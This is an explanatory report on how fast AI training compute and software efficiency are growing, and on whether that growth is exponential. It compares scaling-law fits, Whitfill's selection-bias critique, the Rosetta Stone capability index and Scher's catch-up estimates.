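# How fast AI efficiency and effective compute are growing, and whether the growth is exponential

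## What effective compute means and how its growth is described

The effective compute of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the amount of computation that an older reference method would have needed to produce an equally capable model. It combines the computation used to train the model with the efficiency of the training method. The measure is useful because AI systems have improved for both reasons. Developers use several times more computation on their largest models each year, and they also get more capability out of each unit of it. Public records track the growth in computation fairly well, but estimates of the efficiency gains differ widely, and the answer to how quickly AI is advancing depends a good deal on which estimate is right.

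### Training compute and scaling laws

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a large body of examples. Most of these networks use the transformer design, in which an "attention" mechanism picks out the most relevant parts of the input. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish two stages of training. In pre-training, the model is exposed to an enormous quantity of text and other data, and a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their skill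 from post-training. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the usual approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI training runs, lists xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

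The standard measure of success in pre-training is loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss, or some other measure of performance, from the inputs to training. The version that Lu sets out has one term for model size and one for data:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L₀ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. A developer with a fixed budget does best by balancing the other two terms, and substituting the best choice of N and D leaves a law in compute alone:

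L(C) ≈ L₀ + K·C^(−κ), with κ = αβ/(α + β)

Returns diminish steeply under this law. With κ = 0.063, which Lu uses for illustration, increasing compute tenfold removes about 13.5% of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 60,000 times as much compute.

It is common to redraw this relationship as a straight line, with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal one:

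S = a + b·log₁₀(C)

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds the same b points of capability. A percentage score on a single test does not suit the vertical axis because it cannot exceed 100. The line also only summarizes past experience. Bengio and colleagues note that scaling laws have held over six orders of magnitude in model size but may break down beyond that range. They also note that lower loss does not guarantee commercial value. OpenAI, for example, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

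### Effective compute as a shift of the line

Suppose researchers find a better optimizer, a better network design or a better way to filter training data. The same capability now takes less compute, so the scaling line moves to the left. Epoch AI, in an essay on software progress, uses this picture to define effective compute:

E = C × g

Effective compute is g × C, where C is the training compute spent and g is the efficiency gain over the reference method. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, g is 10, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the reference method. Replacing C with g × C in the equation of the line raises capability at a given budget by b·log₁₀(g). Software progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability. Many sources call it algorithmic progress, but the essay uses the broader term because better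 data may account for much of the fall.

All this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, so that one value of g holds for both small and large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that does not need this assumption. For a reference method A and a new method A′, it defines a function f(C) such that A′ with C/f(C) operations matches A with C operations. The compute-equivalent gain at scale C is f(C), which is constant if the lines are parallel. The paper's retraining experiments suggest that f varies with scale for the switch from an older design to the transformer.

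Researchers can sometimes estimate the gain roughly from published results, without new experiments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes a search for pairs in which a smaller model with some enhancement outperforms a larger model without it. If the smaller model took 10²² FLOP to train and the larger one 5 × 10²², the enhancement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute. The comparison is most reliable when the two models differ only in size, data and the enhancement, which is hard to arrange.

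Effective compute depends on the performance measure chosen. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, calls it a relative metric, harder to measure than training compute because someone must first choose that measure. If a change in the training data helps only with mathematics, g could be large on a mathematics test and close to 1 on the prediction of ordinary web text. Estimates also depend on the level of performance chosen. For image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, and found that efficiency doubled about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a doubling about every nine months and argued that AlexNet's accuracy is low enough that using it as the target tends to understate progress. A doubling time of m months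 is a yearly factor of 2^(12/m), so the two results are roughly 1.7× and 2.5× a year.

Cheaper or faster chips raise C, not g, because they let a developer afford more operations. Lu argues that if the definition of compute includes savings from low-precision arithmetic and better low-level code, the baseline moves and real efficiency gains become hard to distinguish from changes in how compute is counted.

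Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger or larger one, also complicates the definition. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the student, but part of that saving comes from the compute already used to train the teacher. According to Epoch AI's essay, distillation lowers the compute needed to reach capabilities that some model already has, but doesn't give access to higher ones. A g estimated from distilled models therefore overstates the gain the same method would produce at the frontier.

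### How the two factors compound

Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the same figure for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000× in total over the period. Most of the growth comes from spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5× a year, while chip performance per dollar has improved about 1.5× a year since 2023.

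Longer training runs have also contributed to compute growth, but they may soon stop doing so. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs make little economic sense. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

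Effective compute grows each year by the yearly growth in raw compute multiplied by the yearly software progress. With raw compute growing 5× a year, software progress of 3× a year would make effective compute grow 15× a year, or about 50,000× over four years (625× from raw compute times 81× from software). Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× a year for software progress, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At 10×, effective compute would grow 50× a year, or about 6 million× over four years, and software would contribute more than raw compute (10,000× compared with 625×). The range of 4× to 6× a year for raw compute makes only a fivefold difference over four years, so nearly all the uncertainty about effective compute comes from the software factor, g.

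*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* combined a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 with efficiency gains to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which implies a g of 25. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same method to two OpenAI language models, GPT-2 and GPT-4, released about four years apart. Raw compute rose roughly 10,000×, more efficient pre-training contributed perhaps another 5× to 50×, and the paper concludes that effective compute rose between 100,000× and a million×. The paper also cautions that, because scale and efficiency complement each other, multiplying them is a fair guide to the value of small increases in each but not to what would happen if one grew by many orders of magnitude while the other stayed fixed.

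### Shapes of growth

The worked example used a constant yearly factor. Whether the factor is really constant is a separate question from its size. The table shows four shapes of growth that cover most of the possibilities under discussion. E₀ is the starting value, t is time in years, and each series starts from 1.

| Shape | Formula | Values in years 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | E₀ · a^t | 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 (a = 10) |
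| Super-exponential | E₀ · a^t · r^(t(t−1)/2), with r > 1 | 1, 10, 200, 8,000, 640,000 (a = 10, r = 2) |
| Hyperbolic | E₀ · T/(T − t) | 1, 1.25, 1.67, 2.5, 5, and infinite in year 5 (T = 5) |
| Step-like | E₀ · a^t · J^n(t), where n(t) counts the jumps so far | 1, 10, 100, 5,000, 50,000 (a = 10, one jump of J = 5 in the third year) |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. In super-exponential growth, the factor itself rises, so the line bends upward. In the table, the factor goes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. The formula shown is one of many that produce super-exponential growth.

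Hyperbolic growth is super-exponential growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, T. It can start very slowly. In the example, the first three doublings take 30, 15 and 7.5 months, each half as long as the one before. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic fit can describe a process only until some limit slows it.

Step-like growth is steady progress interrupted by a jump or a sudden change of rate. If the yearly factor switched from 10 to 20 after the second year, the series would run 1, 10, 100, 2,000, 40,000. With only a few noisy data points, a smooth super-exponential curve might fit that series about as well as two straight lines on a logarithmic axis. But the curve implies that the factor will keep rising, while the two lines imply that it will stay at 20.

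### Why the axis matters

Claims about exponential progress often rest on charts of capability rather than compute, where the same history can look straight or steeply curved depending on the vertical scale. One such measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, as in the scaling line above, a constant gain in points each year means that effective compute (E) grows by a constant factor each year, which is exponential growth.

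Working out how fast effective compute is growing from the index requires separate evidence on how the score responds to compute. A rise of 14 points a year is consistent with effective compute growing 15× a year, if each tenfold increase adds about 12 points, or 50× a year, if each tenfold increase adds about 8.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents the method behind the index, reports that estimated capability rises linearly over time, even though its statistical model uses no information about dates or compute. But the straightness of the line depends on the size of a point, which comes from an assumed S-shaped curve linking an AI model's ability to its test scores. Stretching the upper part of the scale would keep every AI model in the same order but bend the line. Compute-equivalent gains are safer in this respect, because finding g requires knowing only that two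 models perform equally well, and equal scores remain equal however the scale is stretched.

Researchers also sometimes take the logarithm of data before fitting a curve, which changes what the curve means. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several growth curves on measures that include the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% success. The analysis fits curves to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000.

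### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims that AI is becoming "more efficient" or "better" by some factor each year can refer to quite different things. Here, software progress means a fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, such as that of an earlier model.

Inference cost for a fixed capability is the cost of running a model with that capability. A smaller model reduces both training compute and inference cost, but the two need not fall at the same rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example. When developers scale parameters and data together, a method that reaches the same capability with a third of the parameters also needs a third of the data, so training compute falls ninefold while the cost of each answer falls only threefold. Market prices also depend on factors such as chip costs and profit margins. Lu cites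 a fall of more than 280× in the inference cost of GPT-3.5-level performance between late 2022 and late 2024, equivalent to efficiency doubling about 4.1 times a year. Lu also cites 0.75 doublings a year for training efficiency in image recognition, but cautions that the two rates are not directly comparable.

Frontier capability is how good the best existing model is. It depends on both training compute and efficiency, so it can rise without any software progress if someone pays for a larger training run. It can also rise while training compute falls. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which outperforms it on a range of benchmarks.

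## Estimates from statistical fits to published language models

Rising scores alone do not show how much compute and efficiency each contributed. But many research papers also give a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, and all of them have a publication date. With enough of these records, researchers can use a statistical fit to try to separate the effect of more compute from the effect of newer methods. An often-cited estimate of software progress in language models comes from a fit of this kind. According to that estimate, the compute required halves about every eight months.

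### Origins in image recognition

The approach grew out of a more direct measurement. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained open-source versions of well-known image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations required. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44× less compute than AlexNet, from 2012. Moore's law, the long-run trend of improvement in computer chips, would have given about an 11× improvement over the same period. In machine translation, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61× less compute.

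Retraining the models allows a clean comparison, but small choices changed the result. Smoothing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step adjusts the parameters, often raised a model's measured efficiency by 2× to 4×. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, at almost the same accuracy, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. The accuracy target can matter even more. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated that an easy target and a hard one could give rates of progress that differ by about a factor of ten. They therefore dropped the fixed target and fitted one equation, with terms for compute, data and year, to published results at many levels of accuracy. Their nine-month halving time had a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

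### Adding time to the scaling law

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to text. They collected about 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had all the information the fit required. They then kept at most three models from any one paper. Every model had a score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank, three long-established collections of test text. The score was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

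The scaling law for parameters N and training tokens D describes one fixed training method. Ho and colleagues let the method improve with the calendar, so that each parameter and each token is worth more every year:

N_eff = N·e^(pt) and D_eff = D·e^(qt)

Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and p and q are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. With q = 0.7, for example, a data set does the work of one twice as large a year earlier. Putting both expressions into the scaling law gives:

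L = L₀ + A·(N·e^(pt))^(−α) + B·(D·e^(qt))^(−β)

Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is C·e^((p+q)t). The efficiency gain g therefore grows by a factor of e^(p+q) each year, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(p+q) years.

The fit estimates p and q indirectly. Multiplied out, the data term is B·D^(−β)·e^(−βqt), so the fit estimates β, which measures the benefit of more data, and the product βq, which measures the benefit of a later date. Dividing βq by β gives q. In Ho and colleagues' NeurIPS version, βq is about 0.038 and β is about 0.030, so q is about 1.27. The matching figure for parameters, p, is close to zero. Together, p and q imply that efficiency grows about 3.6× a year.

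That rate is a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers. If β were at either end of its 90% interval, 0.020 or 0.050, and the time term were unchanged, the rate would be 6.7× or 2.1× a year.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Their preferred variant gives each test set its own A and B and sets the floor L₀ to zero, because L₀ cannot be estimated reliably from the data. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. The time terms for parameters and for data are not statistically significant on their own, since a fit that makes one larger tends to make the other smaller. Their combined effect on compute is more stable. Epoch AI's essay on software progress reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the estimated gain from data efficiency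 to parameter efficiency.

### From halving times to yearly factors

A halving time of eight months is a yearly factor of about 2.8×. The published estimates differ slightly between the paper's first version (a 2024 preprint) and the conference version. They also depend on whether they use the preferred variant alone or pool several variants. The table converts each halving time into a yearly factor.

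| Version | Basis | Halving time in months (interval) | Yearly factor (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred variant | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Preprint | Ten best variants | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| NeurIPS | Preferred variant | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| NeurIPS | All variants | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

The NeurIPS abstract gives a rounded estimate of eight months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. That interval is equivalent to yearly factors of 1.5× to 64×, the range Epoch AI now lists beside a central estimate of 3×. It looks much wider than the 5 to 14 months in the preprint's abstract. Epoch AI attributes the difference to updated data. The later interval also comes from the pooled set rather than the preferred variant, and the preprint's pooled interval was already wide.

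The upper end of the range deserves little weight. Rounding the doubling time from 1.7 months to 2 lowers the estimate from 133× a year to 64×, and Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of such fast rates. The lower end, 1.5× a year, is about the pace of Moore's law, a doubling every two years.

### The 22,000-fold total

Ho and colleagues also extrapolate from their result to estimate that, between 2014 and 2023, better pre-training methods improved performance as much as about 22,000× more compute would have. The data set begins in 2012, but the estimate covers only nine years because the earliest model with known training compute is from 2014. Nine years contain 14.4 halvings at 7.5 months each, and 2^14.4 is roughly 22,000. A rate of 2.8× a year sustained for eleven years would give about 90,000×.

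Compounding makes any such total very sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving time of exactly eight months gives about 12,000×. The slow end of the NeurIPS interval gives about 30×, and the fast end gives 18 quadrillion×, which is implausible.

The data set also contains no direct observation of a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, because early researchers did not train models large enough for such a comparison. As a rough check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. The compute required halved every 11.7 months for performance near that of Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and every 16.6 months for performance near that of ALiBi, a later transformer. Those times correspond to efficiency gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year, slower than the main estimate but inside its interval. Each figure is based on only a few models.

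Extrapolating to 22,000× also assumes that an innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. The largest innovation in the period was the transformer, and a modified fit estimates its compute-equivalent gain at 9.6×, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 34.5×. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 23% of the total, or two years of average progress. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to account for the 22,000× by experiment. They suggest that growth in compute may explain more of it than the steady discovery of new methods.

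### Dividing the credit between compute and software

Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. Multiplying the two factors gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Physical compute accounts for a little under 60% of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

The fitted equation can also estimate how much of the improvement in perplexity came from compute and how much from better methods, but the split depends on the order in which the two are added. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. More compute alone would bring it down to 60, better methods alone to 80, and both together to 50. Compute contributes 40 points if it is added first but only 30 if it is added second. Ho and colleagues use Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. In this example, compute would account for 35 of the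 50 points and better methods for 15.

By this method, larger models and data sets account for about three quarters of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and more efficient use of data accounts for the rest. Scale accounts for 87% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model. Across the pairs of models they compared, Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement to scale and 5% to 40% to software. They think software's share fell mainly because investment in compute accelerated, since their estimates show no clear slowdown in software progress after the transformer appeared. They offer these shares as illustrations, and any error in the fitted β or the time terms carries over to the shares.

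### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Newer models use better methods, but they also use more compute. For example, a hypothetical model from 2020 took 10²² FLOP to train and scores 40 points, and one from 2022 took 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 70. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, compute explains the whole rise and there was no software progress. If it adds only 10 points, compute explains 20 of the 30 points. The other 10 must come from better methods, so software progress over the two years was equivalent to another tenfold increase in compute, or 3.2× a year.

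These two models alone cannot show which answer is right. Adding a model from the same year with a different amount of compute can resolve this. Suppose a second laboratory trained one in 2022 with 10²³ FLOP. The table shows the result of the fit for each of three possible scores.

| Score of the second 2022 model | Inferred value of a tenfold increase in compute | Inferred software progress |
|---|---|---|
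| 55 | 15 points | none |
| 60 | 10 points | 3.2× a year |
| 65 | 5 points | 100× a year |

This works only if both laboratories use equally good methods. Suppose a tenfold increase is really worth 10 points. If the better-funded laboratory also has better methods, the second model might score 55 instead of 60. The fit would then attribute the whole gap between the laboratories to compute and show no software progress. If the laboratory with less compute has the better methods, its model might score 65, and the fit would show software progress of 100× a year, which is absurdly high.

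A fit can also count anything else that changes with the date as software progress. Ho and colleagues cannot tell better data from better use of data, but this report counts both as software progress. It does not count changes in how researchers test their models, some of which affect perplexity by about as much as a year of progress in the fit, which lowers it by about 10%. In one experiment that they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed-size training set cut perplexity on WikiText, which is made of Wikipedia articles, from 8.27 to 5.59. To check for the effect of such differences, they refit the equation to models that had all trained on the training portion of the test collections. The halving time was 5.7 months, close to the preferred variant's 6.1 months, so differences in testing seem a smaller worry than differences between laboratories.

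### Whitfill's critique

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) shows how differences between developers' methods can bias these estimates. In the equation that Ho and colleagues use, efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill adds a term for how far each developer's methods are above or below the trend. He proves that, under mild conditions, the estimated rate of progress is too low if developers with better methods use more data, and too high if they use less. For simplicity, the proof covers only the data term, but the same argument applies to parameters.

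The correlation could be positive or negative. A company that can assemble the largest data sets probably also has skilled engineers and good methods. But a company whose methods already give it the best product has less reason to pay for more scale. To test the effect, Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, using the real data-set sizes and dates. The fit gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the sizes of these errors depend on how much variation in methods he assumed.

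Whitfill's evidence that the real estimate is too high comes from β. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, roughly nine times the value of about 0.04 that he takes Ho and colleagues to have fitted. The rate of progress is the time term divided by β, so a first-pass correction divides the growth rate by about nine. This applies to the exponent, not the yearly factor of 2.8×, so the halving time would lengthen from eight months to six years and efficiency would improve by about 12% a year.

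Whitfill acknowledges that the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where scaling laws with quite different exponents make similar predictions. An improvement of 12% a year is also hard to reconcile with their direct comparisons, which do not use β and in which the compute needed to match an earlier model halved every 12 to 17 months. Those comparisons are sparse, but they would have to be badly unrepresentative for the full correction to be right.

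Anson Ho, the first author, accepts much of the criticism in the essay for Epoch AI. He concedes that the assumption of equal methods is clearly false and calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks severalfold software progress a year is likely, because different methods give rates of that order. He also cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with about the same compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. He takes this to imply progress of 2× to 5× a year.

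The agreement between methods is weaker support than it looks because Whitfill's objection applies to almost every estimate based on existing models, so several of them could be wrong in the same direction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later paper, reduces the problem by measuring the benefit of compute only within families of models that share a training recipe. Whitfill prefers experiments that assign compute or methods at random. If those aren't possible, he suggests looking for events that changed how much compute developers used without changing the quality of their methods.

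### What a constant rate can show about the shape of growth

This fit assumes exponential growth, so even an unbiased version could not test for it. The terms e^(pt) and e^(qt) make efficiency grow by the same factor every year, and the data determine only the size of that factor. If efficiency had improved 2× a year for four and a half years and then 4× a year for another four and a half, the total gain would be about 12,000×, the same as from a constant 2.8× a year. With models spread evenly over the period, the fit would give a rate close to 2.8× a year and would not show that the rate had changed.

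Ho and colleagues tested for a single change of pace by allowing different rates of progress before and after a cutoff at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but say the test has too little statistical power to rule out a smaller one. Variants of the equation in which the scaling exponents could change predicted held-out results almost as well as the preferred one, so the data are about as consistent with methods that change how performance scales with compute as with a steady yearly gain.

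Later work has kept the exponential assumption. Ho and Whitfill, in an essay on whether AI could speed up its own development, assume a constant rate of software progress when they estimate the returns to research. They describe the evidence for a constant rate as quite weak and note that reasoning models might have marked an acceleration. The data in *Algorithmic progress in language models* cover only pre-training and end in 2023, before the first reasoning models appeared.

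## Estimates from capability indices and from smaller models catching up

Ho and colleagues scored language models by perplexity, so their estimate captures only improvements in predicting text. Much of the progress since 2023 has been in mathematics, coding and other tasks that depend heavily on post-training. Benchmark scores reflect those gains, and estimates based on them are mostly higher, though they range from about 3× to 60× a year. Some researchers build an index of capability and estimate how much of its rise extra compute can explain. Others choose a level of capability and track how the size of the smallest training run that reaches it changes over time.

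### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is informative only for a while. Weak models all score near zero on it, and a few years later strong ones all score near the maximum. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and co-workers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind joined 38 benchmarks into one long scale by assuming that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 2, GPT-4 would score 27% and GPT-5 would score 75%.

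The team estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models. The fit can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both. To ensure plenty of overlap, the team dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The team set the scale's arbitrary zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

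Between 2023 and 2025 the best available model improved by an average of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), a period that includes a possible speed-up in 2024. The rate is fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, since refits to random subsets of them gave 0.43 to 0.64. A single capability score doesn't capture some specialization. For instance, several Claude models do better than the fit predicts on software engineering and worse on a test that involves images.

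### From capability units to efficiency

To convert units of capability into compute, the team used a scaling line:

C = k·ln(F) + b

F is training compute, and k is the capability a model gains when compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The intercept b measures the quality of the training method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

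The team estimated k from three families of Meta's open models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, so better methods cannot explain why the larger ones score higher. The average slope is k = 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by about 0.39 units.

If methods had not improved, a rise of 0.55 units a year would have required training compute to grow by e^(0.55/0.168), or about 26×, every year. This is the growth in effective compute. The team calculated b for each frontier model, excluding distilled ones, and found that it rose 0.297 units a year, which is equivalent to software progress of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Dividing 26 by 6 implies that the frontier models' actual training compute grew about 4.5× a year, close to the 5× a year in Epoch AI's records.

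The weak point is k, because it sits inside an exponent. The table repeats the calculation with the slope from each family.

| Family | k | Growth in effective compute | After dividing by 4.5 | Published estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21× a year | 4.7× | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16× a year | 3.5× | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98× a year | 22× | 20× (7× to 50×) |

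A lower k means that extra compute raises capability less, so better methods must account for more of the observed rise. The team was suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it. Each family contributes only four models, so the value of k applied to the whole industry comes from twelve models made by one company. None of the twelve is a reasoning model, and the benefit of extra compute could well differ for reasoning models.

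Using every model with a compute estimate provides more data, but it again makes the effects of compute and time hard to separate. A line fitted to all the models, ignoring their release dates, has a slope of 0.22 and implies software progress of 2.7× or 3.5× a year, depending on which models count as the frontier. That slope is probably too steep, because it also includes the effect of better methods. When the team added release date to the regression, the estimate of software progress rose to 20× a year (95% interval 7× to 40×), which corresponds to a k of about 0.12.

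### Following the smallest training run

The other approach does not need k. A researcher picks a level of capability and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. If the record was 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, 10²⁴ a year later and 10²³ a year after that, the compute needed would be falling 10× a year. With real data, the rate is the slope of a line fitted to the records on a logarithmic scale.

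The Rosetta Stone paper tried this on ten overlapping bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide. The rates ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The paper treats them as a check on its main result because each line depends on few models.

Aaron Scher made the same approach his main method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. His data run from March 2023 to September 2025. He set a threshold at every fifth point from 5 to 65 and counted any model that scored at or above it. At a threshold of 30, for example, five models set successive records for the least training compute between December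 2024 and September 2025, and the compute required fell 17× a year.

The median across thresholds is 16× a year, so the compute requirement halves about every three months. The 60× in the title (57× before rounding) is a weighted average of the slopes and corresponds to halving every two months. Scher chose the weights by judgement and gave none to thresholds of 50 and above, where only one or two models set records.

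Scher thinks his approach is better than the Rosetta Stone team's main method because it draws on more models than the twelve that determine k. He also included distilled models. He sees no principled reason to leave them out, since someone catching up with an old capability can train on the outputs of existing models. The Rosetta Stone team excluded them because the student's compute total omits the teacher's. Including them made little difference to the team's estimate, which fell from 6× to 5× a year, although developers often do not disclose which of their models are distilled.

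### Outliers and short intervals

In Scher's data, the compute needed to reach a threshold of 45 falls by about 30,000× a year. The trend line begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, passed the same threshold with roughly a tenth of the compute, presumably because xAI had used more compute than the best methods of the time required. Without Grok 3 the slope is still about 3,300× a year, but all the records at this threshold were set within seven months of each other. Dropping this threshold from the weighted average lowers the headline figure from 57× to about 25×. The median is the better summary because it hardly changes.

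Annualizing an efficiency gain measured over a short interval can produce almost any growth rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. Compounding that fivefold gain monthly for a year would give 5¹², or about 244 million×.

The lines for the lower thresholds probably fall too fast because they start from an unusually large training run. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, although weaker models must have passed at least the lowest of these earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 but is excluded because it has no compute estimate. The method also uses the smallest compute figure on record, so a single underestimate can set the trend. Underestimates for two models pushed an early version of Scher's result to about 200× a year.

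As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher, which implies that the training compute needed fell by about 46× a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so part of the saving in training compute came from using more compute at inference. Scher considers this minor because the cost of any one task is usually small. A commenter on his post replied that inference costs do matter for economically useful work.

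The same critic suspected that later developers had tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. The Rosetta Stone paper tested for this by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Tuning may still inflate the rates somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain most of a fall of 16× a year.

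Scher's overall estimate, which also takes other studies into account, is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. He and his critic disagreed less than it seemed from their exchange. Scher forecast that the compute needed for a score of 65 would fall by a factor of 20 in the year to September 2026, and the critic forecast a factor of 13.

### Comparisons over longer periods

A fivefold difference between two models distorts a yearly rate much less if the models are five years apart, because it then amounts to only 1.4× a year. Comparisons between models several years apart give lower rates than Scher's.

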